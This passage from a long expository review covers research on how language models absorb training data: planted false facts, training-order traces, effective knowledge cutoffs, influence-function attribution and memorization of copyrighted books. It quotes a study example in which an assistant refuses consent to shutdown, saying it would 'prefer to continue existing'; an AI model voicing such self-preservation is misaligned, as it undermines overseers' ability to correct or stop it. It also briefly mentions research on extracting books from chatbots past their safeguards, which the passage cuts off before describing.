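The variety of the documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but a large difference to its answers to indirect ones, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's reworded biographies. It also mattered how consistent the documents were with each other and how directly they stated the claim. Their apparent credibility hardly mattered. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, the results were about the same.

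Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the results on tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave their model 2,000 definitions whose tags always matched their accuracy, and even then the effect was small. Slocum and colleagues gave their model 40,000 documents that all agreed, so any effect of the source could easily have been too small to notice.

Sources do count when conflicting claims are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models shown contradictory statements from different sources consistently favored the more credible sources. This requires no change to the weights, since the prompt contains both the claim and the name of its source.

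A false fact in the prompt has a weaker effect, though. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models often used the fact but dropped it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen the effect by finetuning a model on documents that matched facts stated in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but when challenged, the model still dropped the facts more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

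### A trace of training order

Planted documents come last in training, which may give them an advantage over older text. A model would need some trace of training order to treat recent information differently, and *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) reports such a trace.

They finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers about different famous people, one set after another, again replacing the names with random strings. They then averaged the model's activations for each set and found that the six averages lay in the order of training along one direction. A probe could distinguish people from the first and last sets with over 90 percent accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. In a version with two sets, they finetuned the model to identify which set a string came from, and it was right 79.8 percent of the time.

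Training again on an early set moved its average to the most recent end, so the direction doesn't record when the model was first trained on something. It doesn't only track how recently the model trained on a set either, because more training on a set pushed its average further the same way. And after 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the probe was still about 63 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence couldn't fully explain the signal.

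The study shows that a model could use training order, but not that models do so when they answer questions. Its training data contained no contradictions, and the researchers leave open how conflicting statements from different stages would appear along this direction. They also suggest that a model might use the trace to detect planted facts. However, developers normally shuffle the pretraining corpus, so an article from 2016 may come after one from 2023, and training order doesn't indicate which version of a page is newer.

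### Stated and effective cutoffs

This leaves a model with several versions of the same page and no reliable sign of their age unless the text mentions a date, so the number of copies of each version matters a great deal. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that, as a result, a model's knowledge of a source can be years older than its developer's stated cutoff.

They collected 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various open models predicted each version. Their measure, perplexity, is 2 raised to the average error in bits per token, so a lower value means better prediction. They define the effective cutoff as

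effective cutoff = the month whose versions have the lowest perplexity

For RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, the lowest point was in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data for the cause. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. A 2023 snapshot also contains many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. If a town elected a new mayor in early 2023, most copies of its article would still name the old one.

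Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. Two copies may differ only in spacing or citation numbers, and a filter that looks for exact matches keeps both. Filtering by web address also misses copies. The developers of one Falcon model excluded all of wikipedia.org, but the model still predicted the text of Wikipedia from around January 2020 better than earlier or later versions, because its training data included copies from other sites.

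Deliberately repeating a source in the training data can make a model's effective cutoff match the source's date. The Pile, an older open corpus, included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff of exactly that month. A version of the Pythia model trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. News articles, which rarely exist in several versions, showed no mismatch between the two dates. For *New York Times* articles, the models' predictions became worse at about the time their web data ended.

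Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the wording of a page, so these results don't directly show which mayor it would name. The models are also old, but the problem remains. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates a model's cutoff from its answers, notes that even a single cutoff date stated by the developer is hard to interpret in practice. A search tool helps only if the model uses it, and the paper warns that models with search may not recognize that a question depends on the date.

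## Tracing answers back: which documents made a model say this

Cheng and colleagues could trace RedPajama's outdated knowledge to old copies of Wikipedia because they knew which source to look for. Usually a researcher has only an answer and a corpus of billions of documents. Training data attribution is the attempt to find the documents that led a model to give a particular answer.

A document supports a model's answer if it states or implies that answer. It influences the answer if removing the document from training, or giving it more weight, would have changed how likely the model was to give that answer. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, call the search for supporting documents corroborative attribution and the search for influential ones contributive attribution.

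The passages that most influence a model's answer can be very different from those that support it, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) show in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their 8-billion-parameter model correctly named Germany as the country where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated. But the passage their influence method ranked first, out of 365 million, was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which mentions neither Munich nor Germany. The researchers suspect that the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so by the end another statement of that fact would hardly have changed the weights.

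Someone checking a fact needs supporting documents, but explaining or changing a model's behavior requires influential ones.

### Deriving the influence function

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it and compare the two models' answers. This takes far too much computation for a large model. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the difference without retraining.

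Let θ stand for the list of all the model's weights, and L(z, θ) for the model's error on a document z. Training on N documents looks for the weights that minimize the average error

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Call these weights θ\*. Now give one document, d, a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimize J(θ) + ε L(d, θ) and arrive at slightly different weights, θ_ε. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

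∇J(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(d, θ_ε) = 0

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient of J is also zero at θ\*. If θ_ε is close to θ\*, the gradient of J there is approximately H (θ_ε − θ\*). H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j grows. Putting this into the equation and solving for the change in the weights gives

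θ_ε − θ\* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d is the document's gradient, ∇L(d, θ\*), and H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H.

The last step is from the weights to the answer. Let g_a be the gradient of the model's error on the answer a. The error is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so the two minus signs cancel, and the log-probability of the answer changes by about ε × g_a · H⁻¹ g_d. The factor that multiplies ε is the influence of the document on the answer:

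influence = g_a · H⁻¹ g_d

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A positive influence means the document makes the answer more likely. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the same product of two gradients, without H⁻¹, to explain why a model learns more from definitions with a reliable tag.

A model with two weights shows what H⁻¹ does. Suppose many documents depend on weight 1, so the average error rises steeply when that weight changes, while few depend on weight 2. Let the curvature be 8 for weight 1 and 0.5 for weight 2, with zeros elsewhere in H. If the answer's gradient is (1, 1), multiplying it by H⁻¹ divides the first entry by 8 and the second by 0.5, giving (0.125, 2).

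| Document | Gradient g_d | g_a · g_d | H⁻¹ g_d | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| C | (0, −1) | −1 | (0, −2) | −2 |

Document A has the largest gradient, but it acts on a weight that many other documents hold in place. Document B has a smaller gradient on a weight that changes easily, so it has four times as much influence as A. Document C makes the answer less likely. If the model trained on 1,000 documents, removing B would lower the answer's log-probability by about 0.002, so a probability of 30 percent would fall to 29.94 percent.

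### From two weights to 52 billion

The curvature matrix of a 7-billion-parameter model has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC assumes that weights in different layers don't affect each other's gradients, and it replaces each layer's part of the matrix with a combination of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's activations and one from its gradients.

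Grosse and colleagues also included only the feed-forward layers and treated attention as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports a test of this shortcut on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. The accuracy score was 0.612 with all the parameters and 0.523 with the feed-forward ones alone, which took about a quarter less time per comparison. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages. They also calculated influence for the pretrained model, although the answers came from a finetuned assistant.

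The derivation of influence functions assumes that training reached an exact minimum and that the weights barely move. Neither assumption holds for a large language model, and earlier studies found that influence functions often fail to predict what happens when researchers remove data and retrain. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the scores as describing small changes around the final weights. They expect the method to miss sudden reorganizations during training, such as the formation of a new internal mechanism.

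Even so, the results changed with model size. In one test, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with this answer but otherwise had little to do with it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Both were about wanting to go on living, though few of their words matched the answer.

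A few passages had much more influence than the rest, and the distribution roughly followed a power law. But the total was spread over so many passages that Grosse and colleagues doubt that typical answers come from memorizing a handful of texts.

### Slopes, sums and the Beinecke Library

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare answers that require a fact with answers that require a calculation. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking every document in the corpus for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, from across the training run. Even with this sample, memory limited them to about 80 questions per model.

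Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and the other half asked for simple mathematics, which the models worked out in writing. The 7-billion-parameter model solved two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger model solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. For each answer, the researchers calculated the influence of all 5 million documents, then divided the scores by the answer's information content so they could compare long answers with short ones.

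They searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 percent, for the answer itself.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which the researchers think explains its lower figure. Some of the documents that stated the fact were in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. Ruis and colleagues counted the answer to a mathematical question as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. The figures for these questions were still low, although the sample did contain such documents. For 13 of the 20 sums, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained the result of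 a step but had too little influence to rank in the top 500.

The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) appeared in code or mathematical notation among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents contained a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. Pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents ten times as often as they would by chance.

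If the models use a general procedure, a document that helps with one slope question should also help with the others. Ruis and colleagues found that the influence scores of the 5 million documents were correlated between questions that needed the same type of calculation, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, so each fact seemed to depend on its own documents. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, though the researchers think the layout of the steps explains some of the correlation between the reasoning questions.

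Individual documents usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the answer's information content. This fits the idea that the models draw on many documents for a procedure. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, which fits less well. The researchers say this could be noise, or it could be because a model has to see a fact many times before it can recall it.

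The main weakness is that the study searched only a random sample of the pretraining data. If the models had looked up their sums in rare documents, the sample would probably have missed those documents and left only weak, general ones at the top of the list. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the sums are among the simplest possible and the top documents were so clearly relevant. They also checked the method by removing the most influential examples from a finetuning set and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But this check used finetuning data, and the main experiment covered only pretraining data.

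### Word search against influence

Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by scoring all 160 billion tokens of their model's training corpus, a collection of English web pages called C4. Their method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for each passage once and compresses it from billions of numbers to 65,536. The resulting index takes 87 terabytes and can be reused for any number of questions.

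TrackStar also scales every compressed gradient to the same length before comparing it with the answer's gradient. Without this step and the curvature correction, the method found a supporting passage for only 1.5 percent of facts, because long, irrelevant documents tend to have large gradients and ranked above the rest. Another correction reduces the weight of features that all the test questions share, so that passages don't fill the top of the list just because they resemble the question format.

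Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two methods that don't use the language model being studied. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Gecko, a text embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers, which is used to find passages with similar lists. Each method retrieved ten passages for each of 5,415 facts. To measure support, they had another model judge whether any of the ten stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

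| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word search) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (text similarity) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Word search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90.

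Many of the influential passages seem to have reinforced a guess. When asked where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Other passages were irrelevant, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which was the top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

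The method can also help to explain mistakes. The model gave English as the language of the word "Présent", and one of the top passages was a page that repeatedly states that an entry is "only available in English". In other cases, the passages showed that the test had marked a correct answer wrong. For example, it expected "comedian" for Ricky Gervais and rejected "actor", although he is both. For 28.5 percent of the answers marked wrong, at least one of the top passages stated the model's answer.

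The two kinds of attribution agreed more as models grew. Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher for larger models and later in training. Better models seem to learn more of their facts from documents that state them. This is compatible with Grosse and colleagues' finding that their largest model drew on passages with less obvious connections to the answer. In both studies, larger models drew less on passages that only shared some words with the answer and more on passages related to its meaning, which for a fact are the passages that state it.

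The influence test favors TrackStar, however, because it measures the effect of one training step from the model's final weights, and TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients at those same weights. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training can score low on both. Another laboratory also got a different ranking of the methods. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and measured how much one training step on the retrieved passages changed the likelihood of a sentence the model had written. Training on ten passages found by word search changed it by 57.0 percent, while ten found by TrackStar changed it by 8.9 percent, about the same as random passages. They left out TrackStar's correction for the question format, and they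 counted decreases in likelihood as well as increases.

The method from Berdoz and colleagues briefly trains one copy of the model to make the generated sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then finds the training passages that the two copies predict most differently. This changed the sentence's likelihood by 77.7 percent. For text in the style of particular authors, the method did much better than word search, presumably because a style doesn't depend on a few rare words. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a small model after removing the top 20 to 100 passages, which most studies lack the resources to do. Removing the passages their method chose raised the model's error on the text the most, but they tested only four texts.

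### Searching 4.6 trillion tokens for the same words

Gradient methods have not scaled to corpora of several trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) covers a corpus of this size by looking only for word-for-word matches with the model's answer. It works for the OLMo models, whose developer publishes the full training data, and searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in a few seconds.

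The speed comes from an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Positions where the text begins in the same way are next to each other, as in a dictionary. A search that halves the list at every step needs only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. The tool then traces an answer in five stages:

1. From each word of the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs somewhere in the corpus. It ignores runs that continue past the end of a sentence and runs contained in longer ones.
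2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, judged by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens in the corpus. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the question and the answer as the query.

When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool highlighted the phrase and showed documents containing the same words. The user could then open the original web page and judge whether it was reliable.

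A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model got it from there, because many other pages about the Space Needle could have taught it the same fact. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it, since the words may mean something else in context. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and a line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the data from a later stage of training. The model may still not have copied the line, since Ruis and colleagues found that documents containing the result of a calculation usually had little influence on how a model did that calculation.

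*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the tool as a way to identify memorized content and gives the example of an answer about Celine Dion. One matching run ends with "when she won the 1988", and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". Since the tool reports the longest runs it can find, the corpus apparently contains no document with the whole sentence. The model could have assembled the sentence from common phrases and a fact it had learned from text worded differently, rather than memorizing a passage.

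The tool can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, so on pieces longer than 15 tokens the tool scored roughly 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It did better on very short pieces, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

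### Searching by meaning

Comparing meaning instead of wording avoids this problem. Guide Labs designed its language model Steerling-8B to be easier to interpret than most. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can attribute its output to training data. The developers divided the corpus into about 11 billion chunks and stored a list of 1,024 numbers for each, compressed from 4,096 bytes to 64. The index takes up 808 gigabytes. When they searched for a chunk that was in the index, it appeared among the first ten results 96.8 percent of the time.

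That figure measures the quality of the search, not the influence of the training text. The lists of numbers come from a separate, much smaller model that labels the text, so the index contains no information about how a chunk changed Steerling's weights. The search finds training text that resembles an answer, which helps identify supporting documents.

Even finding a document that supports an answer is hard when the answer gives few clues. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, further trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, then asked them questions that could only be answered from those articles. For each article they also wrote a decoy with the same topic and style but without the facts that answered the questions. They asked the questions plainly and in four disguised forms, such as within a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. The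 best of eleven standard search methods ranked the right source in its top ten for 37.3 percent of the answers. A ranking model they trained to tell sources from decoys reached 52.2 percent. But it had to learn from answers whose sources were known, and for models trained on an ordinary corpus, the sources of most answers are unknown.

### Which text builds an attention head

Influence functions can also start from a part of a model instead of an answer. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, January 2026) used them to trace individual parts of a model, mainly induction heads, back to training data. An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer, and an induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. The researchers replaced the answer's gradient in the influence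 formula with the gradient of a score for this behavior, and considered only the head's own weights.

Then they tested the estimates by training small models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, on altered data. Removing high-influence samples, up to 10 percent of the total, delayed the development of induction heads. Repeating those samples made the heads develop sooner, while removing or repeating random samples had hardly any effect. This is stronger evidence than most attribution studies provide, because it comes from actually changing the training data.

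The influential samples included a lot of text that a developer might throw away, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and meaningless repeated strings. These are full of patterns that an induction head can predict. Artificial text with similar patterns also made the heads develop faster, and patterns extracted with the smallest model worked for the largest.

But the altered models all ended up with induction heads of similar strength. The heads even began to develop when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the samples during the critical period. The influential samples therefore affected when the heads appeared, not whether they did. Almost any large body of text contains enough repetition to produce them.

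### Twelve methods and how far they agree

Studies of attribution use different methods, so their results are comparable only if the methods rank documents similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 finetuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fell into four families, which relied on gradients, the model's internal activations, a separate embedding model, or shared words.

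One test used the scores from one method to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it rose above 65 percent only between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on embeddings.

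Even within a family, two methods can rank the documents differently. Plain gradients and gradients corrected for curvature predicted each other's choices between pairs of documents well, yet their full rankings had negligible correlation. So H⁻¹ matters in real models as well as in the two-weight example. The study didn't retrain any models without the documents, so it can't show which method is right. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the families capture different kinds of influence and that we may need several of them for a full picture. A simpler possibility is that some families don't measure influence at all.

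Matlin and colleagues, also writing in November, argue that with rankings this uncertain, developers should use attribution to discover which properties of text are useful, then test those properties on new data. A ranking of past documents is a poor guide to future training, since the model may have nothing more to learn from a document that helped it before.

Coalson and others tried to make a small model less toxic by removing the training documents that most influenced its toxic output. Removing the top 10 percent reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent, and removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores for whole documents had mixed up toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and penalized the model for predicting about 2 percent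 of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they name a result that would prove them wrong. Their approach isn't worth the effort if rules derived from attribution don't beat data selection methods that use less compute, once the compute spent finding the rules is included.

### Leaving out one painter

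Most tests of attribution remove many documents at once, often a tenth of the data. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*), Dai and Gifford (2026) studied what happens when only one item is missing, using image models rather than language models. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.

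Retraining a model without each picture in turn would take too much computation, so Dai and Gifford trained several components on different parts of the data and averaged their outputs. They assigned each picture to a different combination of components, with the same number of components in every combination. To see what the model would have produced without a picture, they switched off the components that had trained on it. At least one of the remaining components had trained on each of the other pictures, because the combinations were all different and the same size. Few components are needed, since choosing 10 out of 20 for each picture gives 184,756 possible combinations.

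For a generated image, they repeated this for every item in the training set, keeping the same starting noise, and recorded the largest change. An item could be one picture, all pictures of one person, or all works by one artist. Across 24 models trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the largest change shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. In a separate test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images didn't change at all, whichever item was missing.

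Part of this could be dilution. In the derivation above, removing one of N documents changes its weight by 1/N, so the effect shrinks as N grows. Dai and Gifford therefore divided one collection into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, which kept the missing share the same for every training set size. The effect still shrank as the training set grew. It also shrank in ordinary diffusion models that they retrained from scratch with one image left out at a time, although they could do this only for sets of 256 and 1,024 images.

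Resemblance was a poor guide to influence in the larger models. A model trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture that most closely matched a 15th-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model produced a very different picture. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture that most closely matched a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work barely changed the result.

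Dai and Gifford think this happens because many items in a large collection carry the same information, so the others make up for any one that is missing. If so, the effect should appear in other kinds of model too, because the redundancy is in the data. They haven't tested this on text, but it is consistent with the induction heads, which formed even without most of the samples that encouraged them.

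If the explanation holds for language models, it should apply to some answers much more than others. Thousands of pages contain the slope formula, so a model would probably learn it without any one of them. Anya Briar Forger's employer appeared only in her biography, so without that text a model could only guess. The explanation also has exceptions in large image models. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which a model trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of individual training pictures, at a rate of around one in a million.

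## OpenAI's statement that models keep no copies

OpenAI states in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a public help page updated in April 2025, that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". Training adjusts their parameters slightly to reflect patterns in the data, and ChatGPT doesn't "copy and paste". OpenAI compares ChatGPT to a teacher who, after long study, can explain ideas without having memorized the original texts.

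This explanation makes three independent claims: the model contains no files from the corpus, training only changes weights, and the model doesn't reproduce its training text word for word. The first two are correct. The third is correct for most of the corpus but wrong for some well-known books.

### No files in the weights

OpenAI illustrates training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training the model's guesses are nearly random, and later it favors "right", "around" or "back". This is a fair description of how any language model trains. OpenAI also correctly stated earlier, in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), that the finished model "does not retain access to data analyzed in training".

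However, a model that stores no text files can still contain the information in a text, just as a compressed file has no readable sentences but the right program can restore every one. To find out whether the weights hold a particular book in this sense, researchers have to estimate how much text would fit and test what the model produces when they prompt it with the book's opening.

### How much text would fit

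Estimates of how much a model can store vary with the method. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on facts written as triples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found a limit of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues regard their higher figure, 3.6 bits, as a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' procedure with small transformers trained to memorize random labels, and found 0.8 bits. All three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

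The figures for Olmo 3 showed that even 3.6 bits per parameter is far too little to store a whole corpus. The same holds for Meta's Llama 3 models, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose that a model which has never processed a text gives each next token a probability of about one in eight. Each token then costs 3 bits, and storing the corpus word for word would take

15 trillion tokens × 3 bits = 45 trillion bits

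At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version can hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 1/1,600 of the corpus. The table shows the largest share of the corpus that each model could store under each estimate.

| Capacity per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| 2 bits | 0.04% | 0.31% |
| 0.8 bits | 0.01% | 0.12% |

The true shares must be lower, since the weights also have to store grammar, facts and the model's other abilities. So OpenAI is right that a model can't be a copy of its training data.

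By the same calculation, a single book takes up very little of a model's capacity. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 80,000 words, or 105,000 tokens. At 3 bits per token, it takes about 315,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the larger Llama model has room for 800,000 books of that length. So a model can have room for any particular book even though it can't store everything.

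### Two books in the same corpus

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books to find out which books models do store. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this about every 10 characters throughout each book.

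The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1 percent. To reach that threshold, a model must give the right token an average probability of about 87 percent over 50 tokens. If it gave each right token a probability of one in eight, p would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

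They then calculated what share of each book lay within at least one memorized continuation. The share was 96.3 percent for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. The next table uses a stricter threshold of 1 percent and compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta for copyright infringement. All three models trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
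|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, so an average over the whole collection would hide the exceptions.

High probabilities for short passages don't guarantee that a model can produce a whole book in one continuous run, so Cooper and colleagues tested this with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. It wrote a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

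Morris and colleagues argue that reproducing a text doesn't prove a model memorized it, because a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any text. This objection is strong when the prompt is long or contains much of the answer. Here the prompt was a few words and the output was a 304-page novel, so nearly all the information must have come from the weights.

### Ruling out luck

A model might also produce a sentence from a book because the sentence is predictable. To check for this, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Llama models with four books published in 2025, which the models could not have memorized because their training data ended earlier. They report detailed figures for one of the books. Apart from its copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable continuation had a chance of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, far below the threshold.

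They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could continue only four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them widely quoted texts, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably learned them from other documents.

### Why some texts stay

The Phi 4 result suggests that repetition matters. Similarly, the seven largest models from the other developers had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear on many websites. Storing a passage takes the same capacity whether it occurs once or a thousand times, but lowers the model's error every time the passage comes up, so training should favor repeated text.

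Morris and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, training models on carefully deduplicated web text and checking how many passages each model could complete exactly. With little training data, a model could complete every passage from a 32-token opening. As the data grew, the rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the model had not been trained on. The passages the models could still complete were predictable text, so this test detected no memorization in models trained on enough deduplicated text.

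They also tried to tell from a model's error on a passage whether the passage had been in its training data. By their formula, which they checked on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this test becomes no better than guessing once a model has trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, so it may not retain enough of an average document even to show that the document was in its training data.

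Model size also matters. Llama 3.1 8B memorized much less than Llama 3.1 70B, although both trained on Books3. But size and repetition don't explain all the differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49.1 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9 percent for DeepSeek's 67B model and 5.8 percent for Qwen's 72B model. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorized more than older ones. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to training choices, such as how thoroughly a developer removes duplicates. They couldn't test which choices mattered because they studied finished models.

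The length of the opening also affects the result. Llama 3.1 70B could continue about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* when given 50 tokens to start from, and nearly 80 percent when given 800. A low score may therefore mean that the researchers gave the model too little text. In the other books they tested this way, the model could not continue some sections however long the opening was.

### Books from commercial models

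These results come from models that anyone can download and that do nothing but continue text. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025, mostly with books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their most successful runs recovered these shares of the book:

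| Model | Share recovered | Longest nearly exact passage |
|---|---|---|
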